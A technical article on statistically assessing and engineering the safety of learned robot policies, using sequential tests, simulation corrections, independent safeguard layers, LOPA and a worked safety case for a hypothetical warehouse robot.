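Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, between 0 and 1, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the testers choose before they see the scores. The testers conclude that the new policy is better once the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy isn't better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the testers check. With *w* at 0.5, the evidence passes 20 after eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

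Testers can also give credit for completing part of a task, which provides more information than recording only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to existing results for five tasks on real robots and five in simulation.

| | Trials planned | Sequential test, success or failure | Sequential test, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

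Stopping early saves no trials when the two policies perform too similarly. On one real task and one simulated task, none of the tests reached a decision within the planned number of trials. The method also requires independent trials under the same conditions, and it compares two policies without putting an upper bound on either one's failure rate. Stopping early can't shorten a failure-free test either, because supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes, however often testers check the results.

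Partial credit for progress on a task doesn't measure danger. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated run in which the robot puts the wrong object in a bin and still completes its task. Completed tasks get the full score, so the benchmark records wrong grasps and collisions separately. For a safety test, the warehouse operator could instead measure how close the arm comes to a mannequin. Even if fifty runs produced no contact, the distances would still show whether the arm usually passes at 40 centimetres or at 2 centimetres. To estimate the rate of contact from these distances, the operator would have to assume that contacts are extreme cases of the ordinary variation in distance. That assumption fails if contacts happen because the robot occasionally doesn't detect the person.

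### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be wrong about the real robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and in 47 of 50 on a real arm. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by repeating some of the simulated trials on the real robot:

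estimate = average score in simulation + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 92% of 2,000 simulated handovers. The testers repeat 60 of them in the warehouse, where the robot completes 48, compared with 54 in simulation. Its success rate on these 60 is therefore 10 percentage points lower in the warehouse, and subtracting that difference from 92% gives an estimated warehouse success rate of 82%.

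Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a real Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved more than 25% of the real trials. For the VLA π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials.

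The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, this means the correlation between them has to be above 0.5. Running more simulations doesn't remove this limit, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the paired trials. In the π0 experiment, the benefit levelled off after about 500 additional simulations.

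This limit matters most for rare failures. If the robot succeeds in all 60 paired trials, both in reality and in simulation, then by the 3/*n* rule it could still fail in up to 5% of the real situations that it handles in simulation. A million more simulated successes wouldn't lower that figure unless the testers had some other reason to trust the simulator.

### The shortcut that independence offers

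Gottschalk and colleagues show that if the channels of a system fail independently, testing them separately takes far fewer demands than testing the whole system. If two such channels each fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000, both fail together on at most 1 in a million. The testers need the claims about both channels' failure rates to be true, so they allow a 2.5% risk of error for each instead of 5%. Each channel must then handle about 3,700 demands without failure, instead of 3,000.

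| To support 1 failure in a million | Highest failure rate allowed per channel | Failure-free demands per channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system tested directly | – | – | 3,000,000 |
| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| Three independent channels | 1 in 100 | 410 | 1,230 |

A small correlation between the channels' failures removes this saving, and the tests are unlikely to reveal it. Suppose two channels each fail on 1 demand in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, and their failures have a correlation of 0.1. Both then fail together on about 1 demand in 100,000, ten times more often than the target allows. If the testers give both channels the same 3,700 demands, there is about an even chance that neither fails once. With no failures to compare, the testers can't tell whether the channels would fail together. The correlations between Gottschalk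 and colleagues' letter classifiers were far higher than 0.1.

To keep the saving, the testers would have to show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, they would need about 2.7 million pairs of results to show this, even if the true correlation is zero. That is almost as many as they would need to test the whole system directly.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate how many labelled camera images it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. On their most favourable assumptions, showing this directly would take 1.5 trillion images. With two independent perception systems, it would take 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise that to 37 billion.

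Testers might instead try to measure how often the second channel fails when the first has failed. To show that this happens at most 1 time in 1,000, they need about 3,000 failures of the first channel, and the second must handle all of them. If the first channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, collecting that many failures takes about 3 million demands. Fault injection would produce failures faster, but those failures may have different causes from the ones in the warehouse.

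### Several disturbances at once

Developers rely on a similar shortcut when they test a policy under one disturbance at a time. If the robot succeeds in 75% of trials in dim light and in 75% with a displaced camera, multiplying the two rates gives 56% for both together. But if the robot fails from the same quarter of starting positions in both tests, it can handle either disturbance alone from the other 75%. Neither the 56% nor the 75% measures how often it succeeds when the light is dim and the camera has moved.

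Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, compared these figures for six VLAs on simulated tasks. They changed the camera's position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the movements and the wording of the instruction. For each of 400 combinations of task and starting position, they tested every disturbance alone and then all six together, keeping each one's settings the same. They repeated this at three levels of severity.

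For five of the six policies, the share of cases that survived all six disturbances applied one at a time was higher than the product of the six success rates, because the same cases tended to fail under different disturbances. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for the policy OpenVLA-OFT under mild disturbances. Under moderate disturbances, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with all six applied together was slightly higher than the share of cases that survived each one alone, and so also higher than the product. VLA-JEPA's success rate with all six together was 11 points lower than its own share. The sixth policy almost always failed under the combined disturbances, largely because rewording the instruction was already enough to make it fail.

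Similar totals can conceal many changes in individual cases. The published percentages for VLA-JEPA under mild disturbances correspond to these counts:

| | Succeeds with all six together | Fails with all six together |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under each disturbance alone | 313 | 39 |
| Fails under at least one disturbance alone | 35 | 13 |

VLA-JEPA failed in 52 cases when all six disturbances were applied together, and in 39 of them it had succeeded under each disturbance alone. In 35 other cases, it had failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under all six. The totals were therefore nearly equal, with 352 cases in which it succeeded under every disturbance alone and 348 in which it succeeded under the combination.

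Some of these changes may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA samples its actions at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests with a different random seed and found similar rates, but chance alone could also produce similar rates. The OpenVLA-OFT results are stronger evidence because that model's output isn't random. The combination changed 27% of its outcomes under moderate disturbances. The study measured task success on a single simulated arm, so it doesn't show how often combined disturbances would endanger a person.

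The same cancellation can occur when a developer compares two versions of a policy. If both succeed in 95 of 100 tests, the new version may still fail in five situations that the old one handled. The developer can find these by comparing the versions test by test.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

In 2012, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that, under certain conditions, multiplying two probabilities is legitimate even if nobody can show that two channels fail independently. They consider a complex channel A, which almost certainly contains faults, and a channel B so simple that it may contain none. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state on its own. They multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B contains any fault at all:

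P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B contains a fault)

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently, and they may not, because a difficult demand may defeat both. But whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on the demand, since its program is the same every time. If both probabilities in the formula are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no reason to think B is more likely to be faulty. A fault-free B handles every demand, and the formula conservatively assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

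Suppose the warehouse robot's policy, monitor and filter together let a dangerous movement through on 1 demand in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the short program behind the scanner's stop is free of faults. The bound is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. This is an average over two possibilities. Most likely the program never fails, but there is a 1% chance that it has a fault, and people may then be in danger on up to 1 demand in 1,000. Adding robots doesn't spread this risk, because they all run the same program.

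In practice, the engineers don't know either probability exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the specification left out kneeling people, for example, A may fail more often than the tests suggested and B may also be faulty. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a third probability, that of a shared problem so severe that both channels always fail. If the engineers estimate it at 1 in 10,000, the bound rises to 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from the possible shared problem.

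The argument also covers only design faults. A relay can weld shut even if the program is perfect, so hardware failures need a separate calculation. The 99% is a judgment that engineers have to support with proofs, reviews and tests, and two assessors may well disagree about it.

A learned person detector can't serve as channel B, because nobody can plausibly claim it never makes a mistake. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, accept that a simple protection system in a nuclear plant may be free of faults, but rule this out for self-driving software that relies on machine learning. Littlewood and Rushby's argument therefore gives functional-safety engineers a mathematical reason to want a simple last safeguard, though only for hazards the safeguard can detect.

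### How much confidence operating experience gives

Once the robot is at work, every demand a layer handles adds to the evidence. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with an assessor's prior beliefs, but they normally require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less detail and uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with the beliefs the assessor has stated.

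In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that a good system only just meets the stricter figure and a bad one only just misses the other, which makes the two hardest to tell apart. If *c* is the initial confidence, *a* is 1 in 100,000 and *b* is 1 in 10,000, the confidence after *n* independent demands without a failure is

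*c*(1 − *a*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

| Demands without a failure | Confidence that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% |
| 20,500 | 95% |
| 40,000 | 99% |

The 3/*n* rule, which uses no earlier beliefs, requires about 30,000 demands to support the same claim at 95% confidence. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident in the claim needs about 32,700 with the Bayesian method, so weak initial evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

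Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who isn't sure that the outcomes are independent. A run of recorded successes may continue because all the demands are easy, or because whoever checks the results misses the failures. A system that fails on 1 demand in 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of handling a million demands without a failure, whereas a checker who misses every failure always records a success. After enough recorded successes, even a slight initial doubt about the checking can outweigh the belief that the system is good. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls as the successes accumulate.

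If the assessor thinks the software may be free of faults, more successes don't reduce confidence in this way, because a fault-free program would also pass every test. But the possibility that outcomes tend to repeat still limits how confident the assessor can become. Suppose the assessor starts out 70% confident that the program is fault-free and gives a 10% chance that outcomes tend to repeat. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence never rises above about 87.5%, however many demands the system handles.

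An assessor can sometimes be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none, because the failures are evidence against the possibility that each success just repeats the last. The warehouse operator can get some of the same reassurance by deliberately switching off the monitor and confirming that the log records the missed demands.

An operator may care less about the failure rate than about whether the robots will get through the next year without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to calculate the worst-case probability that they will.

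### When the evidence no longer applies

Retraining the policy creates new software, so the count of failure-free demands starts again from zero. Even an unchanged monitor's record may lose its value, because the new policy makes different mistakes. Salako and Zhao cite work on using the old record when there is evidence that the new version is no worse than its predecessor. A higher average success rate wouldn't be enough evidence of this, since the new version could still fail in situations the old one handled.

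Developers can also mislead themselves by retraining and retesting until a version passes. A policy that fails in 10% of trials has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. If developers test five versions that each fail at that rate, there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one passes. Anyone judging the successful test needs to know about the earlier ones.

Moving a robot to a new site can invalidate its test evidence, even if the robot is unchanged, because a test has to include each situation about as often as it occurs in use. Suppose a robot has passed 3,000 people, 30 of them kneeling, without a failure. The 3/*n* rule gives an overall failure rate of at most 0.1% at that site, but the limit for kneeling people alone is nearly 10%. At a site where one person in five is kneeling, the overall failure rate could therefore be as high as about 2%.

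Trials also provide less evidence when they share an operator or a setup. Suppose one operator runs 50 handovers in five sessions of ten and calibrates the cameras once per session. If the calibration decides the outcome of the whole session, the test contains only five independent results. Fifty successes are then compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, compared with 5.8% if all 50 trials were independent. Similarly, Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a policy's success with unfamiliar objects to within 10 points takes about 93 different objects, however often the robot handles each one.

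The person who scores the trials can also introduce errors, especially if they built the policy and hope it passes. Abuelsamen recommends an existing protocol in which the testers write down what counts as success before the first trial. Someone who did not write those criteria then scores the runs, and the testers alternate between policies without knowing which one is controlling the robot.

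## Combining the layers on one robot: a worked example

Before the warehouse robot starts work, its operator has to decide whether the layers together make it safe enough. Gao and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that may cause harm, and risk as the likelihood and severity of that harm. The example uses three hazards: the arm strikes a person, a heavy box falls on someone, and the robot hands over a dangerous item, such as a leaking bottle of drain cleaner. All failure rates, times and prices for this robot are invented.

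### Which layers address which hazard

The table lists the robot's original layers plus the two short programs suggested earlier, the gripper rule and the barcode check. The gripper rule keeps the grippers shut until somebody pulls on the box, and the barcode check refuses listed goods.

| Layer | Arm strikes a person | Heavy box falls | Dangerous item handed over | What the layer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
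| Training data | Policy slows near people | Policy grips securely | Policy sets leaking items aside | Recordings, base model |
| Validation | Trials with a mannequin | Trials with heavy boxes | Trials with staged leaks | Specification |
| Runtime monitor | Calls for a stop | Detects a slipping grip | May recognise a leak | Recordings, base model, cameras, main computer |
| Safety filter | Keeps the arm away | – | – | Cameras, main computer |
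| Scanner's stop | Stops the robot | – | – | Laser scanner, safety controller |
| Force limit | Limits the blow | – | – | Safety controller |
| Gripper rule | – | Prevents early release | – | Wrist sensor, safety controller |
| Barcode check | – | – | Refuses listed goods | Barcode reader, list of goods |

Six layers address the strike, but without the two programs, only the monitor would guard against the other two hazards at run time. A box falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, and stopping the arms won't catch it, so the monitor has to detect the grip slipping before the box comes loose.

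*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends recording each intolerable hazard in a log. Each entry includes who could be hurt, the safeguards, the safe state, the tests and their results, the person responsible, and the changes that would require new tests.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a hazard has enough layers. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies this by the probability that each layer fails when needed. The analyst then compares the result with the risk the company will tolerate. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped originate the method, review its use in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. They say that LOPA gives the risk only to the nearest order of magnitude, and only if the analyst follows its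 rules.

According to *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a layer must prevent the consequence when it works as designed, be independent of the cause and of the other layers' components, and be auditable. Primatech, a consultancy, notes that a safeguard may count for one hazard but not for another. The robot's force limit is one such safeguard.

A dangerous movement by the policy causes the strike. Training data and validation make such movements rarer, but the estimate of their frequency already includes that benefit, so the analyst can't count it again. The monitor shares its base model and cameras with the policy, so it fails the test of independence.

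Bridges and colleagues say that when layers aren't independent, analysts can't use LOPA and need an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree shows each sequence of successes and failures, with the probability of each failure given what has already happened.

A layer's failure probability must also include everything that could disable the layer. Bridges and colleagues give the example of pressure safety valves. In several companies' studies, the valves themselves failed in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 demands. But the probability that somebody had left a neighbouring valve closed, cutting off the safety valve, was between 1 and 4 in 100. The committee writing a handbook on the subject therefore set the failure probability for this arrangement at 1 in 10 until a site could prove that it did better. The same rule applies to the robot's scanner. If technicians doing maintenance leave its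 stop switched off on 1 working day in 1,000, the stop can't have a failure probability as low as 1 in 10,000, however good the hardware is.

Companies don't always follow these rules. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses of fuel tanks for the British safety regulator. Some handled dependencies inconsistently. Others divided a cause into parts and assumed the parts were independent, which may have made the cause seem unrealistically rare. Only one of the seven tested how changing an assumption affected the result, and it varied only one assumption.

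### The arm strikes a person

Suppose the policy moves the arm dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a person. In tests, the monitor misses 1 in 20 of these movements, and the safety-rated stop fails 1 time in 10,000. Each robot has 1,000 encounters a day, so a fleet of 100 robots makes 100 dangerous movements a day, as in the earlier examples.

| Design | Calculation | Dangerous movements that neither layer stops | For 100 robots |
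|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and stop fail independently | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.0001 | 5 in a billion encounters | One in 5.5 years |
| Monitor shares the policy's vision component | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.0001 | 5 in 100 million | One in 200 days |
| Stop also depends on the same camera | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 25 a day |

When the monitor shares the policy's vision component, it misreads many of the same scenes and so misses half of the policy's dangerous movements. The laser scanner still works in those scenes. If the developer replaces the scanner with the policy's camera to save money, the stop fails in half of the cases that the monitor misses.

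Sharing the vision component makes unstopped movements ten times as frequent, and basing the stop on the same camera makes them another 5,000 times as frequent. The second change has the larger effect because the stop provided most of the protection. Even if the monitor never worked, a separate stop would leave only 1 unstopped movement in 10 million encounters, twice as many as with the monitor that misses half. A developer who can separate only one of these layers from the policy should therefore separate the stop.

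The one-half figure for the camera-based stop is a guess, so the operator should check how much depends on it. In the table, the monitor still misses half of the dangerous movements.

| How often the stop fails when the monitor has missed | Unstopped movements per million encounters | For 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | One in 200 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | One in 20 days |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | One in 2 days |
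| 1 in 10 | 50 | 5 a day |
| 1 in 2 | 250 | 25 a day |

A camera-based stop that worked in 99% of these cases would still let through 100 times as many movements as the separate stop. Not every unstopped movement would injure somebody. The calculation leaves out the filter, which would prevent some contacts, and the force limit, which would make the rest less harmful.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare eight ways to arrange learned components and the safeguards around them. They argue that strong assurance needs a conventionally engineered backup that doesn't rely on learned perception. A safeguard such as the camera-based stop, which acts on the same picture of the surroundings as the learned controller, can't provide that assurance, however carefully engineers verify its program.

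They still see a use for less certain safeguards that act before the backup. Nuclear plants often have a limitation system that keeps the plant running within safe limits, so that the shutdown system rarely has to act. The robot's monitor could likewise keep the robot within safe limits, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it.

### The share of hazards with a barrier outside the policy

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes reporting the share of critical hazards that have a barrier outside the policy. This share shows how far a robot's safety depends on its policy. Barriers outside the policy include a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit or interlock, a separately enforced limit on speed or force, and an independently evaluated safety filter.

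With only its original layers, the warehouse robot scores 1 out of 3. The scanner's stop and the force limit guard against a strike, but no such barrier guards against the other two hazards. Adding the gripper rule raises the score to 2, and adding the barcode check then raises it to 3.

But the gripper rule prevents only early release, so a box can still slip out of closed grippers. The barcode check recognises drain cleaner from its label but doesn't detect a leak from an ordinary bottle. If the analyst lists slips and leaks as separate hazards, the same robot has a barrier for 3 out of 5 hazards. Operators who report the share of hazards that have a barrier should therefore publish the list of hazards with it.

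*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* cautions that the share doesn't measure the remaining risk, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors, timing and hardware. For the strike, a stop that uses the policy's camera can still count as policy-independent, because it acts without any output from the policy. Using that camera would leave the share unchanged but make unstopped movements 5,000 times as frequent. The measure helps find hazards that have no separate barrier, but the analyst also needs to know what the barriers have in common.

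### What each of the four views would change

The table starts from the design in which the monitor shares the policy's vision component and the stop is separate. That design has one unstopped movement in 200 days.

| View | Change to the design | Unstopped movements, 100 robots | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last safeguard must be simple | Slow to 0.25 metres per second near people, and carry only goods with known contents | Still one in 200 days, but with gentler contact | 23% fewer trips and a narrower range of goods |
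| Learned safeguards are needed | Give the monitor its own camera and base model, and train it to recognise leaks | One in 5.5 years | $400,000 for equipment, and more false stops |
| Safety comes mostly from the policy | Add 2,000 recordings of work near people | One in 700 days | $20,000 for each new version |
| Accidents arise between the layers | Have the robot leave boxes on a table for people to collect | One in 400 days | 83 minutes per robot per day |

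The estimate of lost trips assumes that the robot spends a tenth of its driving time near people, at 1 metre per second. At a quarter of that speed, this part takes four times as long, so a 100-second journey takes 130 seconds. Separation distances also shrink, but the robot has to leave unlabelled goods to human staff.

The new monitor costs $4,000 per robot and is assumed to miss only 1 dangerous movement in 20, as it did in the tests. It is also the only change that adds a run-time check for leaking bottles. If it raises a false alarm in 1 encounter in 100, each robot stops ten times a day for 30 seconds each time, losing five minutes a day.

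For the policy, the calculation assumes that better data reduces dangerous movements by a factor of 3.5, as curation did for task failures in two of the earlier experiments. Making the recordings and running 3,000 trials with a mannequin take 100 hours each, at $100 an hour. This cost doesn't grow with the number of robots. The new monitors would cost twice as much as one round of training and testing for a fleet of ten robots, and 20 times as much for a fleet of 100. Better training may also reduce slipping grips, and the robot has no separate barrier against those.

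We assume that half of the dangerous movements happen during handovers, and that putting a box on a table takes 10 seconds longer than handing it to someone. Using the table for 500 boxes a day would add 83 minutes, and the robot would never have to open its grippers above somebody's feet. An operator with little money could start with this change, but it wouldn't suit a robot that helps a patient who can't reach a table.

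None of these improvements to the policy or the handover would make a camera-based stop acceptable. Cutting the policy's dangerous movements by a factor of 3.5 would still leave about seven a day unstopped.

### The safety case

Engineers justify a release with an assurance case, or safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. They also want people to challenge the case, so the operator should record any doubts.

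The operator's main claim about the strike is that a dangerous movement goes unstopped in at most 1 encounter in 10 million within the operating domain. The operator gets this figure by multiplying the policy's rate of dangerous movements, 1 in 1,000 encounters, by the stop's failure rate, 1 in 10,000, without relying on the monitor. Multiplying the rates is justified only if the conditions that make the policy dangerous don't also disable the stop.

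| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The policy moves dangerously in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 trials with a mannequin, without a dangerous movement | People reach out and step back in ways a mannequin doesn't |
| The stop fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000 | Rating of PL d, review of the program, daily tests | Somebody may leave it switched off |
| What makes the policy dangerous doesn't disable the stop | Analysis of shared parts, trials with fog and low battery voltage | A kneeling person may be hidden from the cameras and the scanner |
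| The force limit keeps any contact below the limits for the body | Measurements with the heaviest box | Somebody's head may be at shelf height |

The doubt about kneeling people is enough to defeat the main claim. In the earlier example, a person kneeling behind a pallet was hidden from both the cameras and the scanner in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous movements. These cases alone would leave 1 unstopped dangerous movement per million encounters, ten times the claimed limit. More trials with standing mannequins wouldn't resolve the doubt. The operator could keep the robots away from low shelves, or install a ceiling camera and test how well it detects kneeling people.

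Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a narrower operating domain makes assurance easier. They suggest dividing the domain into small parts, each with its own conventional backup, and using a reliable detector to select the right backup. In the warehouse, the scanner's stop could protect people in the aisles, while a low speed and the force limit protect them at the packing table. The safety controller could use markers in the floor to locate the robot, so the choice of backup wouldn't depend on the policy.

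The new policy also has to pass a release test. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes three conditions that a model must meet in every critical situation, so that good results in easy situations can't compensate for bad ones elsewhere. In a hypothetical warehouse, two models each complete 1,000 trials with people present.

| | Model A | Model B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task success | 94% | 91% | Tested separately in each situation |
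| Unsafe actions | 12 | 2 | – |
| 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe actions | 1.91% | 0.60% | 1% |
| Response time, met in 99% of cases | 180 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |

Model A is better at the task but fails the safety and timing conditions. Model B meets both, but its upper bound of 6 unsafe actions in 1,000 would be too high to support the operator's claim of 1 in 1,000.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends that the person responsible record the decision as go, conditional go or no-go, along with the exact configuration tested. If the policy passes, a conditional go would suit this robot. The operator could start with ten robots, keep them away from low shelves, have them leave boxes on the table, and exclude bottles of chemicals, since no separate barrier detects a leak. If the main claim is true, the ten robots would make about one unstopped movement in 1,000 days.

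Bloomfield and Rushby describe how experience can support expanding a deployment gradually. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs without failure for some time, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long again. A year without failure on ten robots would therefore support running 100 robots for a year. This reasoning applies to the short program behind the scanner's stop as long as conditions stay the same, but it does not apply to the learned policy.

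### What to test again after a change

When any safety-relevant component of a robot changes, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* treats the robot as a new unit that needs a new assessment. The dependencies in the safety case show which tests to repeat.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Failure rates of the policy, and of the monitor if it learned from the same recordings | Trials with people or mannequins, and the monitor's response to the new policy's mistakes |
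| Policy or base model | The same, and the response time | The same trials, response times, and joint failures of the policy and monitor |
| Camera or its software | Performance of the policy, monitor and filter | Calibration, response times, and trials with fog and glare |
| Scanner or safety controller | Reliability of the stop, force limit and gripper rule | Stops, stopping distances, contact forces and grip release |
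| Site | Operating domain, stopping distances and list of hazards | Hazard analysis, stops on the new floor, and any unfamiliar situations |

A new policy leaves separate barriers such as the force limit intact, but it can still weaken the numerical claim. If the new policy moved dangerously in 1 encounter in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, dangerous movements that the stop fails to prevent would become ten times as frequent, even if the stop stayed the same.

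The task success rate may not show the effect of an update. In one of the proposal's hypothetical examples, new camera software leaves the success rate at 96%, but the 99th-percentile response time rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, above the 100-millisecond limit. The operator should restrict the robot's movement, halt the update and restore the last approved version. Before trying again, the operator can run the new software alongside the old without letting it control the motors.

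A change of site can matter just as much. If a different floor finish reduces braking from 2 to 1.2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 0.7 metres more separation from an approaching person. A change in the mix of work can also lower performance, even if the robots stay the same. In another hypothetical example, a difficult kind of task grows from 5% to 20% of a fleet's work, which lowers the fleet's average success rate from 96.2% to about 94.3%.

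Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking lesser claims during operation to notice gradual changes. For instance, the operator could record each time an arm comes within 40 centimetres of somebody. Frequent violations by one robot may indicate a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or the safety case.

Bridges and colleagues would also investigate every time one of the last two layers had to act or someone found a layer out of order. They estimate that companies should record 20 to 100 such near misses for every accident with losses, but that the chemical industry records only about two.
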